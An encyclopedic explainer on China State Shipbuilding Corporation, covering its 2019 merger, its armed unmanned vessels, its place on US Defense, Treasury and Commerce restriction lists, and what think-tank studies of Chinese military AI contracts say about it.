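# China State Shipbuilding Corporation in US Sanctions Lists and Studies of Chinese Military AI

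## What is CSSC, and what unmanned vessels does it build?

China State Shipbuilding Corporation Limited (CSSC) is a state-owned shipbuilder based in Shanghai. It builds merchant ships and dominates warship construction for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It also designs armed uncrewed vessels. The US Defense, Treasury and Commerce Departments have each put CSSC, or parts of it, on lists that restrict or discourage business with it. Several American research institutes have examined its role in China's military use of artificial intelligence (AI).

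### The 2019 merger and the company's units

CSSC in its present form dates from 26 November 2019, when the older CSSC merged with the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC), another state shipbuilder. The Maritime Executive's *Beijing Gives Green Light for CSSC CSIC Merger* recounts that CSSC had spun off its northern operations as CSIC in 1999, and that by 2019 CSIC held the Dalian, Bohai and Wuchang shipyards and many research laboratories. Eight listed subsidiaries of the two groups announced the merger plan on 2 July 2019, according to the defence publisher Janes. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it, and SASAC, the body that holds the government's shares in large state-owned companies, announced the approval that October. SASAC's one-sentence announcement called the deal a joint restructuring and gave no price or share ratio. Xinhua's *China greenlights merger plan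 of two shipbuilding giants* (2019) adds only that the two would form one corporation under SASAC's administration. Both companies already belonged to the state, so the merger changed the management of their assets more than the ownership.

The merger created the largest shipbuilder in the world. The Maritime Executive's *CSIC-CSSC Re-Merger Completed* (2019) reports that it has a fifth of the global market and more than 300,000 employees. The law firm Clifford Chance (2021), which advised CSSC on the competition filings, puts the combined assets at 790 billion yuan, or about $115 billion.

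The names can mislead readers of older documents. In a text from before November 2019, "CSSC" means only the part of the industry that CSIC did not have, and "CSIC" means a group that is now part of CSSC. Some of the trade press called the merged firm "China Shipbuilding Group", but Xinhua Silk Road's *Chinese shipbuilding giants announce merger* (2019) shows a founding ceremony under the English name CSSC.

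Naval News' *China Shipbuilding Group is now the World’s Largest Shipbuilder* counts 147 research institutes, business units and listed companies in the merged group. For the purposes of US sanctions, three kinds of unit matter:

- Research institutes design ships, weapons and electronics. Many go by a number, such as the 716th in Lianyungang and the 702nd in Wuxi.
- Shipyards build the hulls. Jiangnan and Hudong-Zhonghua are in Shanghai, Guangzhou Shipyard International in the south.
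- Listed companies sell shares to outside investors. CSSC Offshore & Marine Engineering, for example, trades in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and it used to bear the name of the Guangzhou yard.

US departments often list one of these units rather than the parent. A ban on buying shares does not affect an institute that has no shares to sell, and an export restriction on one yard does not automatically apply to a neighboring yard. Work on a vessel may also be divided among units. One institute may design it, a yard elsewhere may build it, and the parent may then exhibit a model of it abroad.

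### Intelligentized warfare and the meaning of "autonomous"

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as moving from mechanization to informatization to intelligentization. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines mechanization as bringing in advanced machinery, informatization as using networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization as using AI and other emerging technologies. The PLA is working on the last two at the same time. Intelligentized warfare, then, is the PLA's term for war in which AI and related technologies shape sensing, decisions and weapons.

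Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defence industry so that each can use the other's technology. Probasco and colleagues give a reason for it that bears directly on a company like CSSC: China's big defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs, so the PLA increasingly goes to commercial firms. In shipbuilding the policy also has a cruder use, which is volume. CSSC experts whom Cheung and Au (2025), in *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations*, cite argue that civilian facilities could mass-produce unmanned boats in a crisis, and that civilian vessels convert easily into military ones. (USV stands for unmanned surface vessel; the underwater equivalent is a UUV.)

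"Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. Under remote control, a person steers the vessel and fires its weapons over a communications link. A vessel with autonomous navigation finds its own way and avoids other traffic, but a person can still make every decision to attack. A vessel with autonomous target selection chooses what to attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, so a vessel that only steers itself is not an autonomous weapon.

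Writers on the subject often don't distinguish remote control from autonomy. *China's Intelligentized Maritime Strategy* (Clark, 2025) uses a US National Research Council definition in which autonomy runs "from teleoperations to fully intelligent systems". That definition counts a boat steered from shore with a joystick as an autonomous vehicle.

### JARI and JARI-USV-A

CSSC inherited its best-known unmanned boat, the JARI, from CSIC. CSIC's 716th institute, the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, named the boat after itself and announced its launch on 21 August 2019, three months before the merger. Wong's *China's CSIC expands unmanned surface warfare portfolio with JARI USV* identifies the 702nd institute as co-developer and notes that CSIC had marketed the design at exhibitions for several years.

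Army Recognition's *China launches world-leading 'JARI' unmanned warship USV* (2019) relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that the boat has a phased-array radar, vertically launched missiles and torpedoes, for use against aircraft, ships and submarines. These are large claims for a boat of about 20 tonnes. Wong calls the weapons on the exhibition model "proposed", and neither account describes a live firing. The institute declared the boat combat-ready on the day of its launch, as Shephard Media's *Chinese shipbuilder launches ‘combat-ready’ JARI USV* also reports. Warships normally go through several sea trials first, although CSIC said it had already tested the design extensively in the laboratory and at sea.

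According to CCTV, people can control the JARI remotely, and it can also use AI to navigate and carry out combat activities "once it receives commands". That phrase could mean that a person assigns the target or only that a person starts the mission, so it is unclear whether anyone has claimed that the boat can choose targets autonomously. The institute conceded in a statement that the boat needed further tests before it could be fully autonomous. This is probably the most reliable sentence in the launch publicity, since the institute had no reason to understate what its product could do.

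Clark nevertheless lists the JARI among boats that demonstrate coordinated swarming. The Chinese analysts whom Cheung and Au summarize are more cautious. They say that current swarms of unmanned boats still depend on remote control by microwave link, and that the boats may stop working or run out of control if an enemy jams the link. Their evidence comes mainly from Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea, not from tests of the JARI. Still, it is a reason to assume that boats of this kind depend on remote control unless a demonstration shows they can do more.

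The JARI-USV-A shares the name but is a small warship. In March 2022, CSSC showed a model of what looks like its forerunner in Riyadh. Janes' *WDS 2022 Chinese shipbuilder unveils new unmanned combat surface vehicle* (2022) lists that design at about 340 tons. That December, reports appeared that construction had begun on a large unmanned ship from the 716th institute. Sutton's *China Builds World's Largest Uncrewed Warship* (2024) reports that the analyst Tom Shugart spotted the vessel in the water at Guangzhou Shipyard International in late October 2024. Its designer, yard and parent company are therefore all on record, which is not true of most Chinese unmanned vessels.

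| | JARI | JARI-USV-A |
|---|---|---|
| First seen afloat or launched | August 2019 | October 2024 |
| Length | 15 m | 58 m |
| Width | 4.8 m | 23 m |
| Displacement | about 20 tonnes | 420 tons (Sutton) or 500 tonnes (China's defence ministry) |
| Claimed top speed | 42 knots | 40 knots |
| Claimed range | 500 nautical miles | 4,000 nautical miles |
| Weapons | missiles and torpedoes, according to CCTV | apparently 4 to 12 vertical missile cells and two torpedo tubes |

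The ministry's figure comes from *Airshow China 2024* (Rahmat, 2024), which covered the ship's public debut that November in Zhuhai, which hosts China's main arms and aviation show. The Riyadh model was only 18.1 metres wide, so some of the growth since 2022 may be real. Neither Sutton nor Rahmat explains the gap between 420 and 500.

Sutton calls the ship's armament unclear and judges it partly from trade-show models. He is also unsure whether the Chinese navy wants the ship. He thinks it may be a speculative project, and takes its appearance at Zhuhai as a sign that CSSC is looking for customers. This fits a later report by Novichkov (2025), *NAVDEX 2025*, of an updated model on CSSC's stand at a naval exhibition in the Gulf. The company has also shown a broadly similar design, the Thunderer A2000.

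There is less evidence of autonomy for the JARI-USV-A than for the smaller JARI. The JARI-USV-A has a small bridge for a human crew. Sutton points out that this is common on large unmanned vessels, because people handle harbours and crowded waters more easily than software does, and regulators may require a crew anyway. Neither he nor Rahmat describes a test of remote control, autonomous navigation or autonomous targeting. Chinese industry does report long autonomous voyages by other vessels. *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (China Daily, July 2026) describes a 4,206-kilometre round trip between Zhoushan and Sanya by a vessel in the 100-ton class. A similar report about the JARI-USV-A would settle whether it can navigate autonomously, but not whether it can target autonomously.

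### Under water

CSSC's first well-known proposal in this field was the "Underwater Great Wall", a network it unveiled in 2015. Clark describes it as combining seabed hydrophones, acoustic buoys, unmanned vehicles and fibre-optic links to track submarines in the South China Sea. Processors on the seabed nodes and vehicles would detect anomalies locally, so fewer people would have to listen to raw sound. The network also has civilian uses in ocean research and disaster monitoring.

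According to Clark, the project has at least two working deep-sea listening arrays, one in the Mariana Trench and one near the island of Yap. Both are far from the South China Sea, and Clark does not say that CSSC built or runs them. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, describes a wider Chinese scheme called "Transparent Ocean", with sensors from the seabed to space and AI to combine their data. Sullivan judges the scheme still far from mature. It seems safest to credit CSSC with the 2015 design and leave open how much of it has been built.

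It is hard to find out who made the large underwater vehicles. The military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included eight. Sullivan counts at least three of the HSU-100 type, which are about 15 metres long and probably for reconnaissance, and five of the AJX002 type, which are 18 to 20 metres long and meant for laying mines. Sullivan names no builder for either type. Defence Blog's *China displays new unmanned warships* names no builder for the surface boats in the same parade, which the organizers credited with "autonomous detection and identification" and swarm attacks. CSSC is the obvious guess, given its share of naval work, but it has competitors. Zhuhai Yunzhou, a company outside the group, also makes unmanned boats, including one that can stay submerged for over a month.

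There is stronger evidence that CSSC builds a larger type. In October 2025, China was testing at least two underwater vehicles off Hainan, each 40 to 42 metres long, the size of a small submarine. Sullivan infers from models CSSC has published that they are diesel-electric, and reports that CSSC claims a range of 3,000 nautical miles submerged and 10,000 on the surface. The models can carry torpedoes, mines and smaller drones, but Sullivan sees little or no indication that the vehicles at sea are armed. The link to CSSC is a good inference from the match between the models and the vehicles, but it is weaker evidence than a photograph at a named yard.

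A submerged vehicle of this size must navigate by itself for long stretches, because radio barely penetrates seawater. This conclusion rests on physics, as nobody has published a test result. Sullivan notes that Chinese institutes are compiling libraries of submarine sounds and training AI to read sonar images, and infers that such vehicles may one day attack submarines on their own. That forecast concerns the whole class of vehicle, and the ability has not been documented in any CSSC product.

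CSSC's role is clearer for the ships that would carry these vehicles. In September 2026, *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* (Honrada, 2026) reported that China was building what may be the world's first dedicated mothership for the largest underwater drones. A smaller version emerged a month later, and *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) names its builder as Guangzhou Shipyard International, the yard where the JARI-USV-A appeared.

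### New vessels in 2026

Several other unmanned craft with no known maker appeared in 2026. Sutton (2026), in *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)*, published pictures of a navy minehunting boat on exercise, with a cockpit for an optional crew. The navy also brought a model of a 20-tonne-class underwater vehicle to the Zhuhai airshow of 7 to 13 December. Xinhua's *Chinese navy ships arrive in Zhuhai for 16th Airshow China* (2026) presents the show as a display of the navy's progress in unmanned and intelligent warfare. *第十六届中国航展海军专场新闻发布会举行*, a report by 王, 刘 and colleagues (2026) for China's national radio, lists the model among the exhibits but does not mention a builder.

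In November, satellites photographed a new three-hulled ship, about 55 metres long, at Jiangnan, a CSSC yard. Trevithick (2026), in *New Exotic Chinese Trimaran Naval Ship Caught On Satellite Imagery*, cautions that construction may have begun elsewhere. By 5 December the ship was in dock at Zhuhai, and a model at the show made its purpose clearer. Rogoway (2026), in *China’s Mysterious Trimaran Is An Ultra-Modular Uncrewed Arsenal Ship*, describes an uncrewed warship with gun turrets at the bow and bays for containers that hold missiles, sensors or drones. The photographed ship may be a slightly smaller demonstrator. Rogoway does not discuss how it steers or who would choose its targets.

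The new unmanned ship may be CSSC's. In October the organizers said that CSSC planned to bring a new unmanned vessel of the 500-tonne class to Zhuhai, according to *珠海航展首次开放海上展区 静态展出海军现役舰艇* (2026), a report from the Shanghai business outlet 第一财经. The ship is a natural candidate because it appeared first at a CSSC yard and then at the right port in the right week. But the defence ministry also gave 500 tonnes as the figure for the JARI-USV-A in 2024, so the October announcement could equally refer to a new version of that ship.

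## Which US lists name CSSC, and what does each one forbid?

The Defense Department lists CSSC because the Chinese state owns it, and the listing bars Pentagon contracts with the company. The Treasury lists it as part of China's military-industrial complex and bans trades in its securities. The Commerce Department lists many of its institutes for trying to obtain American goods for the PLA, and restricts exports to them. None of the official entries gives unmanned vessels or AI as a reason. An American shipping line could order a tanker from CSSC without breaking any of these rules.

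### The Defense Department: from the 2020 list to the 1260H List

The Defense Department first listed CSSC under Section 1237 of the defence act for fiscal 1999, which covers "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. It released its first list under that section on 24 June 2020, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military* (2020). The alert's copy of the list has separate entries for CSSC and CSIC, although the two had merged seven months earlier.

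That list lasted a year. Congress had meanwhile set a new test in Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal 2021, and the department published its first list under that section in June 2021. Later that month, it withdrew every designation made under the older law (Department of Defense, 2021).

Because the law changed, reports disagree about when CSSC was first listed as a Chinese military company. The Defense Department had listed it under the earlier law more than four years before January 2025, but some reports treated 7 January 2025 as the start. MarineLink (2025) wrote that CSSC and its trading arm "made the list" that day, which could describe a new entry or a repeated one. CSSC was on the 1260H List by that date at the latest.

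The department released the current list on 8 June 2026. It has 188 entities, according to the press release, the Department of War's *DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies in Accordance With Section 1260H* (the Department of War is the Defense Department's newer name). The law sets two conditions, which Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) sets out:

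- The company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and it must operate directly or indirectly in the United States.
- It must also either have sufficient connections to the PLA or another body under the Central Military Commission, the party organ that commands the PLA, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

In practice the department accepts more connections than that summary suggests. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* lists CSSC only on the ground that it is "indirectly owned by SASAC", even though SASAC is a civilian body. The one-sentence entry also covers one named subsidiary, China Shipbuilding Trading.

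The department makes no military-civil fusion finding about CSSC, China's main warship builder, but it does make one about AVIC (the state aircraft maker), CASIC (a state missile and space company) and COSCO Shipping (a freight company). For AVIC and CASIC, it cites a link to the agency that administers China's defence industry. It also says that COSCO officially acts on behalf of the PLA.

The wording of CSSC's 1260H entry probably reflects how little the department needed to write, not what it believes. One ground is enough for a listing, and the entry for CRRC, which makes trains, has the same wording. But this wording means that nobody can cite the entry as an official finding about CSSC's military work, let alone about AI.

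The department lists CSSC Offshore & Marine Engineering, one of the group's publicly traded companies, in a separate entry. It describes the company as indirectly owned by SASAC and "directly affiliated" with the PLA, and names two of its subsidiaries, a heavy-industry firm in Guangzhou and a ship-leasing company in Tianjin. It does not explain why CSSC Offshore has this tie and the parent does not.

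### The contracting bans of 2026 and 2027

A 1260H listing does not by itself forbid anyone to trade with CSSC, as Morrison Foerster points out. For years its main effect was to harm a company's reputation. Section 805 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 changed that in two steps.

Since 30 June 2026, the Defense Department may not enter into, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or any company it controls (Holland & Knight, 2026). From 30 June 2027, the ban will also cover a listed company's goods or services bought through another supplier. Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, urging contractors to trace such connections now. A contractor that needs more time must give a "compelling justification" and a plan to phase the goods out.

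Morrison Foerster describes the ban on goods made by a listed company as already in force. The Department of War's interim contracting rule, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), suggests otherwise. It implements only part of Section 805 and exempts components, intelligence activities, some telecommunications connections, and contracts awarded before 30 June 2026, even if the department later extends them.

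The first step is unlikely to hurt CSSC much, since the Pentagon was never likely to order ships from it. The second could matter more, because an American contractor may have a CSSC part in its supply chain without knowing it. A related ban, also in force since 30 June 2026, stops the Pentagon from awarding contracts to companies that retain a lobbyist who also works for a 1260H company.

The interim rule defines a "Chinese military company" as one on the 1260H List, the Treasury's NS-CMIC List or, for Chinese entities, the Commerce Department's Entity List. The definition also covers those companies' parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. Parker Poe (2026) warns that the rule therefore extends beyond the 1260H List. For Pentagon contracts, a CSSC yard or institute can count as a Chinese military company even if it is not on the 1260H List.

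### Challenges to a listing, and China's response

A listed company may ask the department to reconsider. It must explain in detail, with evidence, why it should be removed from the list, and it can argue either that the basis for listing it was insufficient or that circumstances have changed.

CSSC can also sue, as other companies have done successfully. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, sued over its June 2026 listing. After a temporary court order, a July revision of the same Department of War rule told contracting officers not to apply the bans to Alibaba on the basis of that listing. The department removed WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, from the list in November under court order. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), a judge found that the department had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested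 in WuXi with the fund's stake in the company.

The department listed WuXi, like CSSC, on the basis of indirect ownership by SASAC. CSSC would have a much harder time challenging that basis, because nobody disputes that the Chinese state owns it. "Indirectly" is an odd word for CSSC, since the department describes AVIC and COSCO as directly owned and China's announcements of the 2019 merger put CSSC under SASAC's administration, but correcting it would only strengthen the case for listing CSSC. CSSC might do better to argue that it does not operate in the United States. Morrison Foerster reports that the department dropped ten entities in June 2026 for that reason.

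Federal News Network reports that the Chinese government has imposed trade restrictions on dozens of American firms in response to Pentagon listings. In *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?*, Shi (2026) reports that analysts think the June list tested a fragile stability that the two countries' leaders had reached at a summit in Beijing.

### The Treasury: a ban on trading securities

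The Treasury put CSSC on its NS-CMIC List on 3 June 2021, the day President Biden amended Executive Order 13959. The amended order applies to companies in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, and to companies that own or control them or that they own or control. The Maritime Executive's *White House Bans U.S. Investment in World's Largest Shipbuilder* (2021) quotes the order's stated purpose, which is to address "the threat posed by the military-industrial complex" of China. CSSC's entry in *Sanctions List Search*, the database of the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has an empty remarks field and gives no further explanation.

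US persons may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, derivatives of those securities, or products designed to give investors exposure to them. The ban took effect for CSSC on 2 August 2021, but investors who already held its securities could still trade them to divest until 3 June 2022.

The parent has no shares on an exchange. OFAC classes it as a private company and gives codes for six of its securities but no stock ticker, so the securities are presumably bonds. Subsidiaries with traded shares need their own entries, and the Treasury has made some, including one for China Marine Information Electronics, which trades in Shanghai. Its former name in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, "China Shipbuilding Industry Group Marine Defense and Information Confrontation", describes its business better. It has the same three dates as CSSC but is not on the 2026 version of the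 1260H List. The annex to the amended order also names CSSC Offshore & Marine Engineering.

None of these listings freezes CSSC's assets. The Treasury's best-known sanctions list names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans must block any property they hold that belongs to a company on that list, and avoid nearly all dealings with the company. OFAC marks CSSC as "Non-SDN", so an American bank can process a payment to CSSC, and an American customer can take delivery of a ship from it, unless another rule forbids it.

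The NS-CMIC investment ban does not cover unlisted subsidiaries. The Treasury normally treats a firm as blocked if a blocked company owns at least half of it, but its guidance does not extend that rule to the NS-CMIC List. An American fund may therefore buy shares in an unlisted CSSC subsidiary, even though CSSC controls it.

### The Commerce Department: export licences

The Commerce Department's Entity List is the one that deals with technology. An interagency committee may add a company if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that its activities are or may become contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The committee adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

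On 18 December 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 25 CSSC institutes and test centres to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gives one reason for all of them: "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" for PLA programmes. In August 2020 the bureau had already listed another CSSC institute, the 722nd, which works on ship communications.

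The aliases the bureau lists for these institutes show the range of warship technology they work on. The 715th is the Hangzhou Institute of Applied Acoustics, the 707th develops navigational instruments in Tianjin, the 709th is the Wuhan Digital Engineering Institute, and the 724th works on ship radar in Nanjing. An unmanned vessel needs all of these technologies. The bureau does not identify any item an institute tried to buy, or the programme it was for, so the rule is not evidence that American parts went into unmanned vessels.

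The same rule added CSSC Huangpu Wenchong, a shipyard in Guangzhou, for a different reason. The committee found that the shipyard and three other shipbuilders were involved in China's efforts to assert unlawful claims in the South China Sea and to intimidate other coastal states.

An exporter needs a licence to supply any of these units with any item subject to US export regulations. No licence exceptions apply, and the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse them unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. These terms are harsher than the same rule's terms for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. For SMIC, the presumption of denial covered only items uniquely required to make advanced chips, and the bureau said it would review other items case by case.

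The bureau did not add the parent company to the list. The words "China State Shipbuilding Corporation, Limited" appear in the rule only at the start of each institute's name, so a quick search can wrongly suggest that the whole group is listed.

A second Commerce list, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of ‘Military End User’ (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020), includes another yard, CSSC Xijiang Shipbuilding, among 57 Chinese names. Its licence requirement covers only a specified set of items, and applications again face a presumption of denial.

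The rule behind this second list matters more than the list itself. The bureau stresses that the list is not exhaustive, so an exporter who knows that one of the specified items is going to a military end user in China needs a licence even if the bureau has not named the customer. An exporter would find it hard to claim not to know that a yard building warships is a military end user. In 2020 the bureau also wrote that a company's presence on the Defense Department's Section 1237 list, which then included CSSC, should raise a red flag. The Section 1237 list is now empty, but the law firm Morrison Foerster advises exporters to check companies on its successor, the 1260H List, with similar care.

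Commerce also has a rule that would automatically apply the licence requirements to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed entities, but it is suspended until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, known in the trade as the 50 percent affiliates rule, in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. In November 2026, days before the suspension ran out, the bureau extended it through *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bureau gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China.

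Even if it were in force, the rule would cover only some CSSC companies. It extends the controls on a listed owner to the companies it owns, so a firm owned by the 716th institute would come under them. The institute's listing would not extend the controls to its parent or to a shipyard that merely has the same parent.

### One vessel, three lists

The 716th institute designed both the small JARI boat and the larger JARI-USV-A. The 702nd institute helped develop the small boat, and the larger ship appeared at Guangzhou Shipyard International. CSSC is the parent of both institutes and the shipyard, but no 2020 Commerce rule or 1260H entry names the shipyard.

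| | Defense Department: 1260H List | Treasury: NS-CMIC List | Commerce Department: 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 716th and 702nd institutes | not named, but CSSC controls them | no shares to trade | on the Entity List |
| CSSC, the parent | named | named | not added |
| Guangzhou Shipyard International | not named, but CSSC controls it | not covered through CSSC's entry | not added |

Suppose an American company makes a navigation sensor that would suit such a ship. The company needs a licence to sell it to the 716th institute, and will almost certainly not get one. It also needs a licence to sell it to the Guangzhou yard if the sensor is among the specified items and the company knows the ship is for the PLA. It may not need one if the sensor is an ordinary commercial product, or if the yard has convincingly described the ship as civilian. The yard could not then lawfully pass the sensor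 on to the institute, because the Entity List also covers transfers within China, but American officials could enforce this only if they found out about the transfer.

The other two lists would not stop either sale. The Treasury's ban would keep the sensor company from buying CSSC's bonds, and the Pentagon could not give a new contract to CSSC or to the yard. Selling to a listed company is not the same as buying from one, so the sensor company could keep its own Pentagon contracts as long as it did not share a lobbyist with CSSC.

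## What do studies of Chinese military AI say about CSSC?

CSSC is one of the PLA's leading suppliers of AI-related goods and services, according to a count of public contracts by the Georgetown research center CSET. The count covers simulators and data processing as well as unmanned vehicles. There is much less evidence about what CSSC's own vessels can do. Researchers who write about Chinese autonomous weapons mostly discuss the PLA as a whole, and when they name the organizations doing the work, they usually name ones other than CSSC.

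### How many AI contracts has CSSC won?

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), and found that CSSC won at least 26 of the contracts. The electronics group CETC won 90, the most of any state company, so CSSC's share was between about 1 and 3 percent. CSSC ranked fourth at best among state companies, behind CETC, CASC (missiles and spacecraft) and the arms maker NORINCO. Even a share this small makes CSSC one of the larger winners, because the PLA spreads these contracts widely. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations, and 25 of them, including CSSC, won 23 percent of the total.

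The notices announce either a winning bid or a purchase from a single supplier. Most come from PLA units and some from state defence companies. McFaul and colleagues first searched the notices for Chinese keywords such as "algorithm", "autonomous" and "unmanned". They then classified each hit twice, once by checking the project title against a second list of keywords and once by asking an OpenAI language model whether the purchase met their definition of AI-related. They accepted the result if both methods agreed, and otherwise a person decided.

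Their definition is very broad. Except for medical systems, it covers anything that may involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may carry them, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. The keywords for titles include "simulation", "data" and "server", so a simulator for training sonar crews could count as much as a self-steering boat. A remote-controlled boat could count too, because "unmanned" was one of the search terms.

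CSSC's figure is also a total for the whole group, because McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent whenever the subsidiary reported the link. This was reasonable for their purpose of finding the big suppliers, but they do not say which of CSSC's units, of which there are well over a hundred, won the contracts or what they sold. The contracts might all be for software on shore, or several might be for JARI boats. McFaul and colleagues give more detail for some other groups, reporting for example that one CASC subsidiary won six contracts, including one for a simulation system for small drones.

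Research institutes like the 716th, which designed those boats, could plausibly have won contracts. Institutes and laboratories under state companies won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half the total value of state companies' contracts. CSSC may also get AI from partners whose contracts do not count towards its total. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has a cooperation agreement with CSSC, won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions.

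The count also leaves out classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues write that it almost certainly understates the PLA's AI buying. About three-quarters of the notices give a price, and these prices total $535.5 million for all suppliers over two years. The average contract with a state company was worth about $750,000, which might pay for a software project but not for a 58-metre warship. China has usually bought major weapons from its state conglomerates without open competition, so any navy order for a JARI-USV-A would probably not be in the data.

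*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier CSET study, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from April to November 2020, when part of CSSC was still listed in the records under its old name, CSIC. CSIC appears mainly as a customer. Its China Ship Research and Design Center placed three orders, including one for an "intelligent loss management system" to help commanding officers carry on with fewer people after casualties. Neither CSIC nor CSSC is among the eleven most active suppliers, although three contracts were enough to get on that list.

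The two studies can't show that CSSC became a major AI supplier between 2020 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues would have found more contracts for almost any large company, because they covered two years and searched with hundreds of keywords, while the other study covered eight months and used 14.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also checked their 273 suppliers against the US Commerce, Treasury and Defense Departments' restriction lists, and only 8 percent were on any of them, according to CSET's summary of the study. McFaul and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 and 2024, with the vast majority of research institutions and of firms that report no state ownership facing no US sanctions. Those firms won 764 contracts, more than the state companies did. CSSC is therefore unusual among the PLA's AI suppliers in being on so many US lists.

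### Who does the naval work?

CSSC is usually not the supplier of the particular AI projects for use at sea that these researchers describe. Of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe, the one closest to an autonomous vessel went to Harbin Engineering University for a model that reassigns tasks among underwater vehicles in a swarm that keeps its own formation.

The same university won several contracts for recognizing underwater targets in 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that it is also suspected of developing the HSU-001, a large underwater vehicle that China paraded in 2019. Only five of the 343 contracts they examined were for autonomous underwater vehicles. The PLA ordered some of these vehicles from Tianhe Defense, which Fedasiuk and colleagues thought was emerging as China's national champion in the field.

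The PLA uses public tenders partly to find outside suppliers, and a CSSC institute that writes control software for a CSSC boat does not need to bid for the job. The data therefore probably overrepresent universities and small firms relative to work inside a conglomerate, and they do not show that CSSC is behind.

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. In many, the PLA asked for ways to find underwater targets, such as using AI to recognize them by sound. In some, it asked for AI to help torpedoes home in on a target. CSSC's 715th institute, which specializes in acoustics, would be a natural bidder. But the requests don't show who won the contracts, and the PLA published them especially to attract companies it had not worked with before.

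The requests are of little use for judging unmanned vessels. Probasco and colleagues excluded most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, leaving them for future CSET research, and found none for major weapons systems. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Other researchers would struggle to trace a request to a CSSC unit, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually.

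*Ship Wars* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, deals with CSSC directly. It sorts shipyards by their ties to China's military industry, so a yard's rank does not show what work, if any, it does on AI.

Testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives more detail on underwater vehicles. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) names the 701 institute, a ship designer, as the maker of the Haishen 6000, a 25-foot prototype that can dive to 6,000 metres. He places the institute under CSIC, more than six years after the merger, so a reader who searches the testimony for "CSSC" could miss it. For the vehicle's equipment, he lists cameras, a positioning system and sonars, including one for finding aircraft black boxes, but no weapons.

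Horowitz reports that by 2021, more than 48 universities and 45 companies in China were taking part in underwater vehicle programmes. He names no builder for the 40-metre vehicles that China was testing in 2025. The developers he mentions for the "Transparent Ocean" sensor network are Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Erickson (2026), in a statement to the same commission, writes that China is rapidly adding underwater gliders and large unmanned vehicles. In his view, the main purpose of China's undersea forces is still to attack surface ships. An earlier CSET article, *Leviathan Wakes*, describes surveying and reconnaissance as the navy's most mature use of autonomous underwater vehicles.

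Sources give different starting dates for the Underwater Great Wall, which CSSC unveiled in 2015. According to the CSET article, the PLA commissioned its construction as early as 2013, while Fedasiuk and colleagues give 2017.

### Would a person choose the targets?

None of these researchers describes a test in which a CSSC vessel chose a target and attacked it without a person's approval. The case for calling the vessels autonomous weapons is an inference from three claims: the vessels carry weapons, their makers advertise AI, and the PLA is interested in autonomous weapons. Each claim has some support, but together they don't show that the vessels are autonomous weapons, because a person could still choose every target.

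The PLA has worked on target recognition software. Fourteen of the 343 contracts from 2020 concerned automatic target recognition, and PLA projects in this field included an algorithm for an unmanned surface vessel. Fedasiuk and colleagues also cite papers by PLA units and defence engineers whose algorithms recognized targets with more than 80 percent accuracy. Many of these algorithms were trained on overhead images of stationary objects, which look quite different from a moving ship seen from a small boat. The results are at least five years old, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the software is probably no longer the main obstacle. But there is no evidence that anyone has installed it on a CSSC vessel and let it control a weapon.

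Fedasiuk and colleagues note that target recognition is necessary but not sufficient for an autonomous weapon. They identify two apparent leaders in developing these weapons in China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shenyang Institute of Automation and a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology. Neither is part of CSSC. Fedasiuk and colleagues also warn against relying on labels, because nearly all the vehicle contracts from 2020 used the word "intelligent" and they could not establish what it meant or whether machine learning was involved.

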